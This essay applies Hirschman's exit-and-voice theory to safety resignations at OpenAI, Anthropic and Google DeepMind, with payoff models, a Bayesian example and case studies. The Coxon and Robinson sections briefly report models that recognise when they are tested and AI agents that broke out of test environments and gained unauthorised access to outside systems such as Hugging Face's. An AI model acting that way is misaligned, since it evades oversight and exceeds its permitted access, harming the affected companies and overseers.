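# Resignations from AI labs as safety signals: exit and voice at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

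## Exit, voice and loyalty among an AI company's staff

Outsiders see little of what happens inside AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many people therefore read it as a warning when an employee who has seen the tests and heard the arguments inside a lab resigns over safety. Since 2020 a series of employees have left these labs in protest or because they no longer trusted their employer on safety. They include Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI in 2024, and the group that quit OpenAI and founded Anthropic.

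Social scientists usually analyse such departures using *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), in which the economist Albert Hirschman examined how people respond when an organisation they belong to or buy from gets worse. Exit means leaving the organisation, which in an AI lab means resigning. Voice means trying to change the organisation by objecting, from inside or in public, instead of leaving. It ranges, in Hirschman's words, "from faint grumbling to violent protest", and in a lab it could be a remark in a meeting, a memo to the board or an open letter. Loyalty is an attachment to the organisation that makes a member delay exit and, in some conditions, use voice instead.

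When Hirschman wrote, economists trusted exit to discipline firms, while political scientists studied voice and paid little attention to people who simply left. He wanted each group to take the other's mechanism seriously, because the two carry different information. Falling sales alert a firm to a problem without identifying it, whereas a complaint can identify what is wrong. A quiet exit from an AI lab, meaning a departure with no public criticism, whatever the private reason, likewise tells outsiders little more than that someone has left.

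### Why the most concerned people leave first

Hirschman started by asking why Nigeria's state railway ran badly even though trucks competed with it for freight. He concluded that this competition had made the railway less likely to improve. The shippers who suffered most from bad service, and would have complained loudest, moved their goods to the road. The railway could cover its losses from public funds, so it carried on much as before. Hirschman saw the same pattern in state schools. When teaching declines, the parents who care most about it, and who can best tell the head teacher what has gone wrong, are the first to pay for private schools.

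This happens because a fall in quality drives out different people from a rise in price. Some invented numbers make the point. A safety researcher values a job at 10 and an engineer values a similar job at 5, and each could find work elsewhere worth 3. If the company imposes a pay cut worth 3 to each of them, the researcher's job is still worth 7 and the engineer's only 2, so the engineer leaves. Suppose the company instead abandons a safety commitment, which costs the researcher 8 and the engineer 1. Now the researcher's job is worth 2 and the engineer's 4, and the researcher leaves, although the researcher valued the job more to begin with. In general, a member stays as long as

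v − sd ≥ o

where v is the value of membership before the decline, d is the size of the decline, s is how much the member minds each unit of it, and o is the value of the best alternative. People with a high s notice the decline early and reach their limit early. Once they have gone, the remaining members mind less on average, management hears fewer informed objections, and a further decline meets less resistance.

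Hirschman argued that the people who care most about quality leave first only if they can find something better, usually at a higher price. If every alternative is as bad or worse, they stay and complain the most actively. For a researcher who worries about safety, the alternative might be another lab with a better reputation, or a university or charity that pays far less. Whether such a researcher leaves early therefore depends a good deal on whether they believe a safer employer exists.

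Leaders may be glad to see critics go. Hirschman observed that Latin American rulers had long encouraged their opponents to choose exile, and called the region's generous right of asylum almost a "conspiracy in restraint of voice". He also had a personal reason to think about the people left behind. Heins (2020) quotes a 1974 remark in which Hirschman recalled that most young Jews, himself included, emigrated after Hitler took power and left a weakened community in Germany. He wrote that neither those who left nor those who stayed could have protested effectively, but that the book's true origin might still be "a carefully repressed sense of guilt".

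### The threat to leave, and what loyalty does to it

The possibility of exit can strengthen voice, because a manager has a reason to listen to an objector who could leave and would be missed. But when leaving is easy, employees also have less reason to learn how to object. Hirschman thought this effect could be serious, since the option of leaving can "atrophy the development of the art of voice". Objecting well takes practice and usually allies, who are hard to find if everyone expects everyone else to leave.

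Loyalty delays exit. In the inequality above, it adds a quantity to the left-hand side, which keeps a member in place after the plain calculation favours leaving. During that time the member has a motive to press for change. The delay helps only if the member might eventually leave, because a manager can safely ignore someone who never will. Hirschman made a similar point about organisations that hold on to members by penalising exit. The penalties also protect management from the threat to leave, which is one of members' strongest means of influence.

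### Vietnam, and harms that nobody can leave

Hirschman used the administration of President Lyndon Johnson as his example of loyalty gone wrong. Several senior officials disagreed with the escalation of the Vietnam War, but none resigned in public protest while it was under way. Hirschman drew on an account by James Thomson, a former White House aide, of how the administration domesticated its dissenters. George Ball, the under secretary of state, argued against the war so regularly that colleagues came to treat him as the official devil's advocate. This let Ball feel that he had done his duty and let the others feel that they had heard the opposing case. But everyone knew in advance what he would say and that he would stay after losing the argument, so the president could disregard his objections without consequence. Thomson also described an "effectiveness trap", in which officials keep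 quiet about a current decision to preserve their influence over later ones.

Hirschman concluded that a government sometimes needs the shock of a respected member resigning and saying why. The equivalent at an AI lab is a public resignation, meaning one whose stated reasons criticise the employer or the industry. By the same reasoning, employing well-known internal critics does not show that a lab acts on their criticism.

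Hirschman's argument about public goods and what he called public evils partly explains why the officials stayed. Public goods and evils affect people whether or not they belong to the organisation that produces them. A customer who changes brands has finished with the old brand, but parents who move a child to a private school still live among people whom the state school educated. A member who understands this may stay, even when staying is unpleasant, because leaving could make the results worse. Hirschman saw that if an organisation seems likely to do more harm as it deteriorates, its members' belief that they must stay to prevent the worst also grows, and leaving becomes harder each month.

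Hirschman's argument fits AI labs closely. Someone who resigns because they think their employer's systems could cause a catastrophe ends their own part in the work and perhaps eases their conscience, but remains as exposed to the catastrophe as before. Hirschman thought that people in this position could reasonably either stay and object or leave and fight the organisation from outside. On this view, a quiet exit is the hardest course to justify for an employee who believes the danger is real, unless they have good reason to think that speaking would achieve nothing. Someone who stays for the salary can also use this reasoning as an excuse, and an observer will struggle to tell them apart from someone who stays out of principle.

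### East Germany and the revision of 1993

In Hirschman's 1970 book, exit and voice mostly work against each other, because discontent released through exit can no longer drive voice. The collapse of East Germany in 1989 did not fit this model. Hirschman acknowledged in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* (1993) that mass flight to West Germany and growing street protests together brought the regime down. He gave particular credit to Detlef Pollack, a Leipzig sociologist who had watched the events at close range and pointed out that they contradicted the model.

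The blog essay *Albert Hirschman on liberalism and nationalism* reprints passages from Hirschman's account of the East German crowds. In Leipzig, people who wanted to emigrate gathered outside a church and chanted "we want out". On 4 September one person answered "I'm staying here", and a week later a whole crowd was shouting "we're staying here". Activists told Hirschman in 1992 that this slogan had partly meant "you won't get rid of us". The two groups kept apart for a time and rather disliked each other, then merged under the slogan "we are the people". In Dresden, five days after a rush for the trains, an elected-style delegation called the "group of twenty" was speaking for the protesters. Pfaff (2006), in *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany*, later used this case to build a theory of collective action in which the mass exit gave protesters a focal point.

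Everyone in East Germany could see that people were leaving and could guess why, and the state could not replace them. At an AI lab, a public resignation by a researcher whom the company needs comes closest to those conditions. It might embolden the colleagues who remain by giving them an event to rally around, which a quiet exit does not.

### Barry's criticism and the formal models

In a 1974 review of Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the political theorist Brian Barry made two lasting criticisms. He called loyalty an "ad hoc equation-filler", a term that Hirschman could adjust to explain almost any outcome. He also objected that Hirschman had merged two separate decisions, whether to leave and whether to speak. Members can speak up or keep quiet whether they leave or stay. This distinction is important for AI labs because a public resignation is both exit and voice, so it doesn't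 fit a simple choice between the two.

Later writers tried to make the theory precise. In Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, exit involves a loss, and an organisation's leaders can prevent it by choosing the right policy. Voice is the capacity to take part in setting that policy. It also involves a loss, but it earns members a share of what everyone gains when nobody leaves. William Clark, Matt Golder and Sona Golder published a different game in 2017, between a government and a citizen. With a company and an employee in those roles, the company first takes away something that the employee values at 1, such as a safety commitment. The employee can leave, put up with the change or object. If the employee objects and the company refuses to give way, the employee decides whether to leave. E is the value of leaving, c is what the employee loses by objecting, and L is what the employee's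 continued presence is worth to the company.

| Outcome | Employee receives | Company receives |
|---|---|---|
| Employee leaves at once | E | 1 |
| Employee stays and keeps quiet | 0 | 1 + L |
| Employee objects, company gives way | 1 − c | L |
| Employee objects, company refuses, employee leaves | E − c | 1 |
| Employee objects, company refuses, employee stays | −c | 1 + L |

Working backwards gives the solution. After a refusal, the employee leaves only if E is above zero. If E is below zero, the company can refuse safely, since it will receive 1 + L instead of L. If E is above zero, refusing brings the company 1 and giving way brings it L, so it gives way only when L is greater than 1. Voice therefore works only for an employee who has a good alternative and whom the company badly needs. Even that employee will leave without objecting if E is greater than 1 − c.

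The game also helps interpret resignations. If both sides knew all the values in the game, no employee would object, be refused and then leave, because an employee who foresaw the refusal would avoid the burden of objecting. When this sequence does occur, the model implies that either the employee overestimated how much the company needed them or the company underestimated how ready they were to leave.

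In *Taking Voice Seriously*, Schoppa argues that models of this kind lose half of Hirschman's insight. They assume that people have already organised or don't need to, which leaves the power to leave as the only source of influence. Schoppa argues that people also organise because they have no way out. Residents who cannot escape a steep rise in the price of water have a strong reason to protest together, and the social ties that make protest possible grow where people stay put. On this account, members have influence through the threat to leave when leaving is very easy and through collective action when it is very hard, and they have the least influence in between. Staff at AI labs are plausibly in that middle range, because other employers want their skills but they have large sums to lose by leaving.

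### From customers to employees

Most of Hirschman's examples concern customers, citizens or members of associations, and four features of work at an AI lab change how his theory applies.

Only an AI lab's staff know which safety tests it ran, what the tests found and who argued for delay. Outsiders can therefore learn something from a resignation that they could not learn by using the product. That information is also harder to check than a customer's complaint, because the person who leaves usually remains under a duty of confidentiality and may have seen only one team's work.

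Labs also pay their staff partly in shares, which employees earn over several years. Someone who resigns early gives up the shares not yet earned, the kind of cost that Hirschman thought would weaken the threat to leave. That loss can also make a departure more believable, as a costly signal, one too expensive for someone insincere to send. But vested equity, the shares already earned, gives employees a reason to leave quietly, because it ties their wealth to the company's reputation even after they leave.

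Managers have power over employees that shops do not have over customers. Hirschman expected loyal members to speak up, but a manager may treat an employee who objects as disloyal, and an employee who wants to seem loyal may say nothing. Employment researchers have added categories for this, such as "toleration", in which an employee knows about a problem but stays and does not raise it. A lab with few resignations and few complaints might have satisfied staff, or staff who tolerate problems they know about.

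Finally, an employee can join a rival. Hirschman described markets in which competition fails because every firm has the same defect. Each firm loses unhappy customers but gains those of its competitors, so it never loses enough of them to make it change. AI labs could exchange worried researchers in the same way. If a lab lost one safety specialist to a competitor and hired another from a third company, its headcount would stay the same, even if both specialists had left their old jobs over the same fault.

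## The case that departures reveal failing safety

OpenAI set up its superalignment team to work out how to control AI far more capable than people. In May 2024 both of the team's leaders resigned, and the company dissolved the team. An article on the legal-affairs site Lawfare concluded that OpenAI had probably stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously. Many observers similarly infer from a departure that something is wrong at the company.

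The argument depends heavily on staff having access that outsiders lack. If a lab began to neglect safety, its safety staff would probably know months before any regulator or journalist did. A public resignation is one of the few ways staff can share that knowledge without the company's approval.

### Why a costly departure is believable

The argument also rests on the cost of resigning, which can make a departure a costly signal by putting off people who do not mean what they say. Let g be what someone gains personally by resigning in public, such as attention or a better job elsewhere. Let c be what they lose in pay, shares and standing, and let m be the value they place on warning people, which is zero for someone who does not believe the warning. A sincere person resigns in public if g + m is greater than c, and an insincere person does so if g alone is greater than c. The act therefore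 separates the two when

g < c < g + m

A resignation proves little if c is small or if g is large, for example when a rival has made a better offer, because an insincere person might resign too. If c is greater than g + m, even sincere people stay or leave quietly, so a lab that pays extremely well may produce few public warnings however worried its staff are.

A departure that meets this condition is good evidence that the person believes the warning. How strongly it suggests that the warning is correct depends on what the person could see and what kind of claim they made.

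Resignation statements usually combine specific factual claims about company conduct (for example, that a team did not receive promised resources), judgements of the company's priorities (for example, that it puts products ahead of safety), and forecasts about the technology. Insiders have their greatest advantage over outsiders on the factual claims, which documents or other witnesses can later confirm or refute. Their advantage is smaller on priorities, because one team sees only part of a company and may mistake an ordinary refusal for neglect. It is probably smallest on forecasts. Insiders know the newest models, but outside experts can read much of the same research, and nobody has yet observed a superintelligent system.

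### Kokotajlo and Leike at OpenAI, 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 and worked on the governance of future AI systems. He resigned in April 2024, writing that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. At the time, departing staff risked losing their vested equity if they didn't sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI. Kokotajlo refused to sign. His equity was worth about $1.7 million, according to The New York Times, and made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

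He kept it in the end because OpenAI dropped the condition in May 2024, after the agreements became public. His refusal is still credible as a costly signal because he expected the loss when he made the decision. Few people would risk most of their family's wealth for the freedom to make a criticism they did not believe.

Kokotajlo's stated reason for leaving was a judgement about how OpenAI would act in future, which outsiders could not check. In an interview with Fortune (2024) that August, he estimated that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and that about 16 were left. He also described a "chilling effect" on publishing research about the risks. The headcount is easier to test than the chilling effect, but a fall in numbers does not by itself show why people left. When Kokotajlo and other current and former staff criticised the company in June 2024, OpenAI replied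 that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was important.

Jan Leike had a better view of how OpenAI's leaders made decisions. He was head of alignment, the research that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and he led the superalignment team with OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who had announced his own departure a few days earlier. Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He added that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time before they reached a breaking point. In Hirschman's terms, he had tried voice before choosing exit. His resignation is more informative than a sudden one because the leaders had heard his objections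 and he had seen how they responded.

Leike's remark about shiny products was a judgement of priorities, but he also made a factual complaint, that his team had been "struggling for compute", the computing power it needed for experiments. OpenAI had publicly pledged 20% of its computing resources to the team when it was created. According to Tech Brew's April 2026 summary of a New Yorker investigation, the team received only about 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware. The pledge covered four years, so a low figure in the first ten months did not strictly break it. Even so, Leike had told the public about a shortage it could not have seen for itself, and reporters found matching figures almost two years later. His complaint is therefore one of the best-supported claims that departing staff have made.

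In a reply on X, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. He did not answer the complaint about computing power.

Leike gave up the leadership of a prominent research team, but he joined Anthropic before the end of the month and continued similar work there. He therefore probably lost much less than Kokotajlo had been ready to lose. His testimony deserves weight mainly because of his position and the later support for what he said.

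### Coxon at Anthropic, 2026

Jacob Coxon, 27, announced on X on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. He saw up close how quickly the models were improving, but probably saw less of how managers weighed safety against speed.

Coxon's sacrifice was unusually easy to see. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees had to stay for six before any of their shares vested. Anthropic was then preparing to list on the stock market at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, so even a small stake might have been worth a great deal. Coxon also said he was leaving the industry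 altogether, so he was not exchanging one lab's shares for another's.

Giving up the shares also helped his credibility because sceptics sometimes suspect that warnings about AI are a form of advertising, since a technology powerful enough to end the world must also be valuable. Coxon pointed out that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic. He still held equity in OpenAI, and so kept a financial interest in the industry, but he accused OpenAI as well and would have lost money if his warning had lowered its value. The publicity weakens his credibility somewhat, because Fortune (2026) reported that his post had more than 150 million views within days, and that kind of attention could be useful to someone looking for a new career.

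Coxon wrote that those who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. Nolan reported that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no competitor to be as careful. He considered the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure on it, but he did not call it fake, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* pointed out. He also objected to private companies making such decisions alone.

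These charges are serious, but they include little about anything Anthropic had done wrong. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared it would do so later, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". His resignation therefore mainly reflects a prediction about Anthropic and a judgement about how competition affects companies.

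Coxon did tell Mills that models recognise when somebody is testing them, which he called "just a daily fact" of working with them. This is worrying because a model that behaves well because it has recognised a test may behave differently in use. He also mentioned the summer's security incidents, but these were already public. OpenAI and Anthropic had announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. His claim about what insiders believe was more novel, and two researchers still at Anthropic publicly confirmed it.

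Neither company immediately answered the Associated Press's requests for comment (*Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, MPR News, 2026). Shortly before, Anthropic had said it was taking action to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in ...".

Later in September, Robert O'Callahan, who had worked at Google DeepMind, resigned from Google because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper and he thought AI was already advancing too fast, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌员工因担忧超级智能辞职* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider report. Google declined to comment. Two other researchers who left Google DeepMind that year, Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels, also gave forecasts as reasons. Chughtai warned that AI progress might be outpacing alignment research, and Engels warned that advanced systems could do serious harm within five years,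 according to Kanchwala's *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* (2026).

### Robinson at OpenAI, 2026

David Robinson could report much more about how a company worked. He led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team and was responsible for writing the safety reports that accompanied its major launches. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) puts the number of those reports at 12. Someone in that job needs to know what tests the company ran before each launch and what the results were. Robinson had been at OpenAI for three and a half years, which he said made him one of its longest-serving employees.

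In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, Robinson announced that he had resigned and called the company's culture "broken". He objected to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, the practice of releasing a system, looking for problems and improving the safeguards in response. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his objection that this method "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. His example was OpenAI's agents breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Robinson wanted AI companies to work like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster.

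Most of this is a judgement of priorities, and Robinson did not blame individuals. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him describing his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who tried to make good choices while the company "sprints from one launch to the next". But he also made a claim that others could check. He wrote that in his time at OpenAI he had never met a colleague with experience of making aeroplanes fly safely, running nuclear reactors without a meltdown or helping the financial system grow without a collapse. OpenAI may have employed such people, but Robinson wrote its launch safety reports and would probably have met them if they had much influence over launches.

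Robinson also wondered whether he should have stayed to argue, but wrote that he and his colleagues were so busy that they "seldom had the chance to consider big changes", let alone make them. Hirschman worried that people who can easily leave never learn to object well. Robinson's account suggests a simpler obstacle, that staff at a company in a hurry have little time to object. Robinson concluded that stronger incentives for safety would have to come from outside.

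OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. He said it was also making changes, including tightening security in research and testing, working more with outside evaluators and improving real-time monitoring. Constantin reported that in the same week OpenAI had shelved the launch of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it failed the company's own safety tests. This supports Pusateri's claim about holding back models, since a company that ignored safety would have released Astra. But it only partly answers Robinson's complaint that OpenAI reacts to problems as they appear, because cancelling a finished model is such a reaction.

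Robinson gave up a senior and well-established position, but he had probably earned many of his shares by then, so his departure is a weaker costly signal than Kokotajlo's. He acknowledged hiring a public relations firm but insisted that the decision to speak was his alone. Someone might well hire such a firm to spread a sincere warning, or to build a public career. His access strengthens his case, since few people outside OpenAI's leadership can have known as much about its launches.

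### How far one resignation should change an observer's mind

A calculation with invented figures shows how much a single departure could reveal. Suppose an observer begins by thinking that there is a 30% chance that a lab neglects safety. Suppose also that in any given year the chance of a public resignation by a senior safety employee is 20% if the lab neglects safety and 5% if it does not. Among 1,000 imaginary labs that fit this description, one year would look like this:

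| | Public resignation | No public resignation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs that neglect safety | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| Labs that do not | 35 | 665 | 700 |
| All labs | 95 | 905 | 1,000 |

Of the 95 labs with a resignation, 60 neglect safety. An observer who learns of one such resignation, and nothing else, should therefore raise the estimate from 30% to 60/95, or about 63%. In a single formula,

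(0.30 × 0.20) / (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.05) ≈ 0.63

How much the estimate changes depends on the ratio between the two resignation rates, here four to one. If senior safety staff publicly resigned from careful labs as often as from careless ones, the ratio would be one to one and the estimate would stay at 30%.

A year without a public resignation is much less informative. Of the 905 labs in the second column, 240 neglect safety, so the estimate falls only from 30% to about 27%. Most of the neglectful labs in the example have no public resignation that year, so the silence of former staff is not strong evidence that a lab is safe.

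The ratio also depends on what the departing employee alleges. A lab that gave its safety team the promised computing power would seldom lose a team leader who complained of a shortage, so a statement like Leike's might justify a ratio well above four. Coxon was not a senior safety employee, and his reasons would have applied at almost any leading lab. Someone who expects the whole industry to lose control of its systems might leave a careful company as readily as a careless one. As evidence that Anthropic neglected safety, his resignation probably has a ratio close to one, though it is better evidence of how dangerous these models seem to the people who train them.

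## The case that departures are poor evidence

A sceptic can accept that Leike and Robinson were sincere and still doubt that outsiders learn much from who leaves an AI lab and what they say. Some of the best evidence for this view concerns people who left and said nothing, because from 2019 until May 2024 OpenAI threatened in its exit papers to take away shares that departing staff had already earned unless they gave up the right to criticise the company.

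### How OpenAI bought silence

OpenAI used a non-disparagement agreement that banned former employees from ever criticising the company. Employees who resigned received termination documents, including a letter requiring anyone with vested equity to sign a release within 60 days to keep it. Kelsey Piper, the Vox journalist who exposed the system, wrote in a passage Willison reproduces on his blog that even acknowledging that the agreement existed would violate it. Employers who want such a promise usually offer severance pay in return, but OpenAI offered only the equity people already had.

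The documents that Vox obtained show how OpenAI pressured departing staff to sign. In two cases the paperwork expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer. When one person asked for two more weeks, an OpenAI representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity". Most people signed. After one person refused and took legal advice, OpenAI threatened to exclude him from future tender offers, the occasional sales that a private company arranges so that staff can turn their shares into money. This threat was almost as strong as the first, because shares that nobody can sell are worth little to their owner. It also allowed OpenAI to say truthfully that it had never taken back anyone's equity.

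Vox published its first report on 17 May 2024. Altman apologised the next day and said he had not known about the provision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the team had noticed it about a month earlier. Vox then published a separation letter, signed by Kwon, that contained the threat. It also published company papers from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI wide powers over former employees' equity. Altman's signature doesn't prove that he knew, because he may have signed without studying every clause. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, later accused Altman in a court declaration of having "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew, according to Fortune (2025). Markov worked for Anthropic, a competitor, by then, but lying in a court declaration is riskier than lying in a post on X.

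On 23 May OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed the exit papers. It also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard papers and released earlier signatories "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). A mutual provision also stops the company from criticising the employee. Senior people are the most likely to negotiate one, so the exception may cover some of the people outsiders would most like to hear from. Former staff were also still bound by their ordinary duty of confidentiality.

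The old terms still applied on 14 May, when Ilya Sutskever announced he was leaving. He praised OpenAI's progress and its leaders, and wrote that he was confident they would build safe and beneficial AGI. Three days later his co-leader Leike accused the same leaders of neglecting safety. Six months earlier, Sutskever had backed the board's attempt to dismiss Altman, although he soon said he regretted it.

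Sutskever may have agreed with Leike but been unable to say so, he may have regained confidence in Altman, or he may have wanted to avoid a second public fight. He would probably have written a similar farewell message in each case, so the message does little to show which is true. For the same reason, it is poor evidence that OpenAI was safe.

This argument weakens the evidence from quiet exits much more than the evidence from public resignations. Leike and Kokotajlo both broke with OpenAI before it withdrew the terms, which if anything makes them more credible.

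### The "Right to Warn" letter

If contracts had been the main obstacle to speaking out, former staff might have revealed a great deal once OpenAI released them. Less than two weeks later, on 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. All four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously, as did two former OpenAI employees. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any lab to sign by name.

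The signatories argued that labs know a lot about the dangers of their systems but have only weak duties to share it. Ordinary whistleblower law did not help them, they wrote, because it focuses on illegal conduct and many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. They asked companies to drop bans on risk-related criticism and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body. They also wanted a culture of open criticism that protected trade secrets. Their boldest request was that companies not punish staff for publishing confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

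The letter described no particular unsafe decision. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) complained that such letters fail to connect general anxiety about AI to the companies' products and policies. It found only one specific complaint in the accompanying New York Times article, Kokotajlo's statement that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied this at the time. Critics made a similar point about Coxon more than two years later. Ian Krietzberg, a journalist at Puck, told Fortune that Coxon's warning was "broad ideas-based, not specific company wrongdoing".

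Platformer also said in the signatories' defence that confidentiality agreements prevented them from giving details. This is plausible, since OpenAI had lifted only its ban on criticism. A former employee could call the company reckless but could still be sued for describing the test results that led to that opinion. Confidentiality therefore tends to remove factual claims from what former employees say publicly, leaving judgements and forecasts.

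People with nothing specific to reveal would write equally vague letters, so missing details are not evidence of a suppressed scandal. The letter is better evidence about the channels for raising concerns, because the signatories had direct experience of those channels and six of them withheld their names.

### What California's law protects

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, gives some lab employees a safer way to pass on details. A company that trains the largest models may not use contracts to stop these employees from reporting certain dangers, or retaliate against them for doing so. If an employee sues and shows that a report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have taken the same action anyway. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an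 anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The act defines such a risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. These employees may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with power to investigate. Robinson's job at OpenAI would probably have qualified and Coxon's at Anthropic probably would not, but neither could have relied on these protections for an essay or a post on X.

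Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that the act leaves out contractors, outside auditors and many ordinary employees, and that its thresholds could lead to long arguments in court. She prefers a proposed federal law, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect anyone in the industry who reports a possible danger in good faith. California employees outside the act's narrow definition keep their general right to report violations of the law. But a researcher worried about a decision that is bad but legal may still find that resigning and speaking in general terms is the safest way to warn the public.

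The act may eventually give outsiders a better measure than resignations. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual anonymized summary of the employee reports the office has reviewed, which can include reports from people who are still in their jobs.

### The departures of February 2026

Even when people speak about why they left, observers often get their reasons wrong. In the second week of February 2026, several people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and CNN described a wave of researchers "loudly ringing the alarm bell". Tech Brew's *One exit after another* acknowledged that their exact reasons varied but concluded that the people responsible for keeping AI safe were leaving over ethical concerns, a description that fits the individual cases poorly.

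Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, published a letter warning that "the world is in peril". The full text, reprinted in *A 'World in Peril'* (Hawley, 2026), attributes the peril to "a whole series of interconnected crises" as well as to AI and biological weapons. Sharma wrote that people at Anthropic "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", but he saw the same failing in himself and in society. He praised his colleagues, said he had achieved what he wanted at the company and hoped to study poetry. Anthropic pointed out that he had not been its head of safety or in charge of its wider safeguards. The letter is credible evidence that his conscience was uneasy, but in it he named no decision that an outsider could investigate.

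Zoë Hitzig's complaint was much more specific. She resigned after two years as a researcher at OpenAI because it was introducing advertisements in ChatGPT. She did not object to all advertising, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). She worried that a company dependent on advertising would be tempted to exploit what people had told the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs. OpenAI had promised to label the advertisements and keep them from influencing answers, but Hitzig did not believe such promises would last, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer*. Outsiders can watch whether OpenAI keeps these promises. If it breaks them, that will support her judgement of its commercial incentives but reveal little about its work on preventing catastrophes.

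OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister in early January, after a leave of absence, and the news emerged in February. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. The company told her that she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false" in a statement carried by The Currency. OpenAI also said that her dismissal had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. The published facts are not enough to tell whether OpenAI punished her for voicing her concerns, which would be more serious than a resignation, or dismissed her for the reason it gave, which would have no bearing on safety.

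The xAI co-founders Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba left the company within about a day of each other. Both posted friendly farewells, and Musk wrote that a reorganisation had "required parting ways with some people". xAI's chatbot, Grok, had recently caused anger by producing sexual images of women and children without consent. A safety dispute was therefore possible, but neither man mentioned one.

Other moves at about the same time had different causes. Senior staff left OpenAI because it was moving resources from long-term research to ChatGPT, according to *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development* (Criddle, 2026). A count of safety researchers quitting Anthropic would include Dylan Scandinaro, who left for a senior safety job as OpenAI's head of preparedness. When staff left Thinking Machines, a younger AI company, in January, a former OpenAI researcher in contact with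 employees there told Fortune (2026) that the departures had "more to do with money than otherwise".

One person can also have several reasons for leaving. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on preparing for AGI, wrote when he left in October 2024 that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for it, but added that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. His main stated reasons were that he wanted more independence and more freedom to publish. Richard Ngo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI and left the following month, told colleagues that unanswered questions about the previous year had made it harder to trust that his work there would benefit the world. He too wanted to discuss his research more openly, but his account includes some lost trust in the company, while Brundage's is mostly about where he could be useful.

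New York Magazine found similar variety when it interviewed eight people who had worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind in October 2026. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the interviews, reports that some feared losing control of the technology, others objected to military work, and some thought they could study unemployment and social change better from outside. Pamela Mishkin, who had led economic research at OpenAI, worried that arguments about extinction and bias left too little attention for workers. Jeff Wu, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, recalled that OpenAI played down the most extreme risks, while Anthropic emphasised danger and needed to see its competitors as evil. He said both companies used their reasoning to justify building more powerful models.

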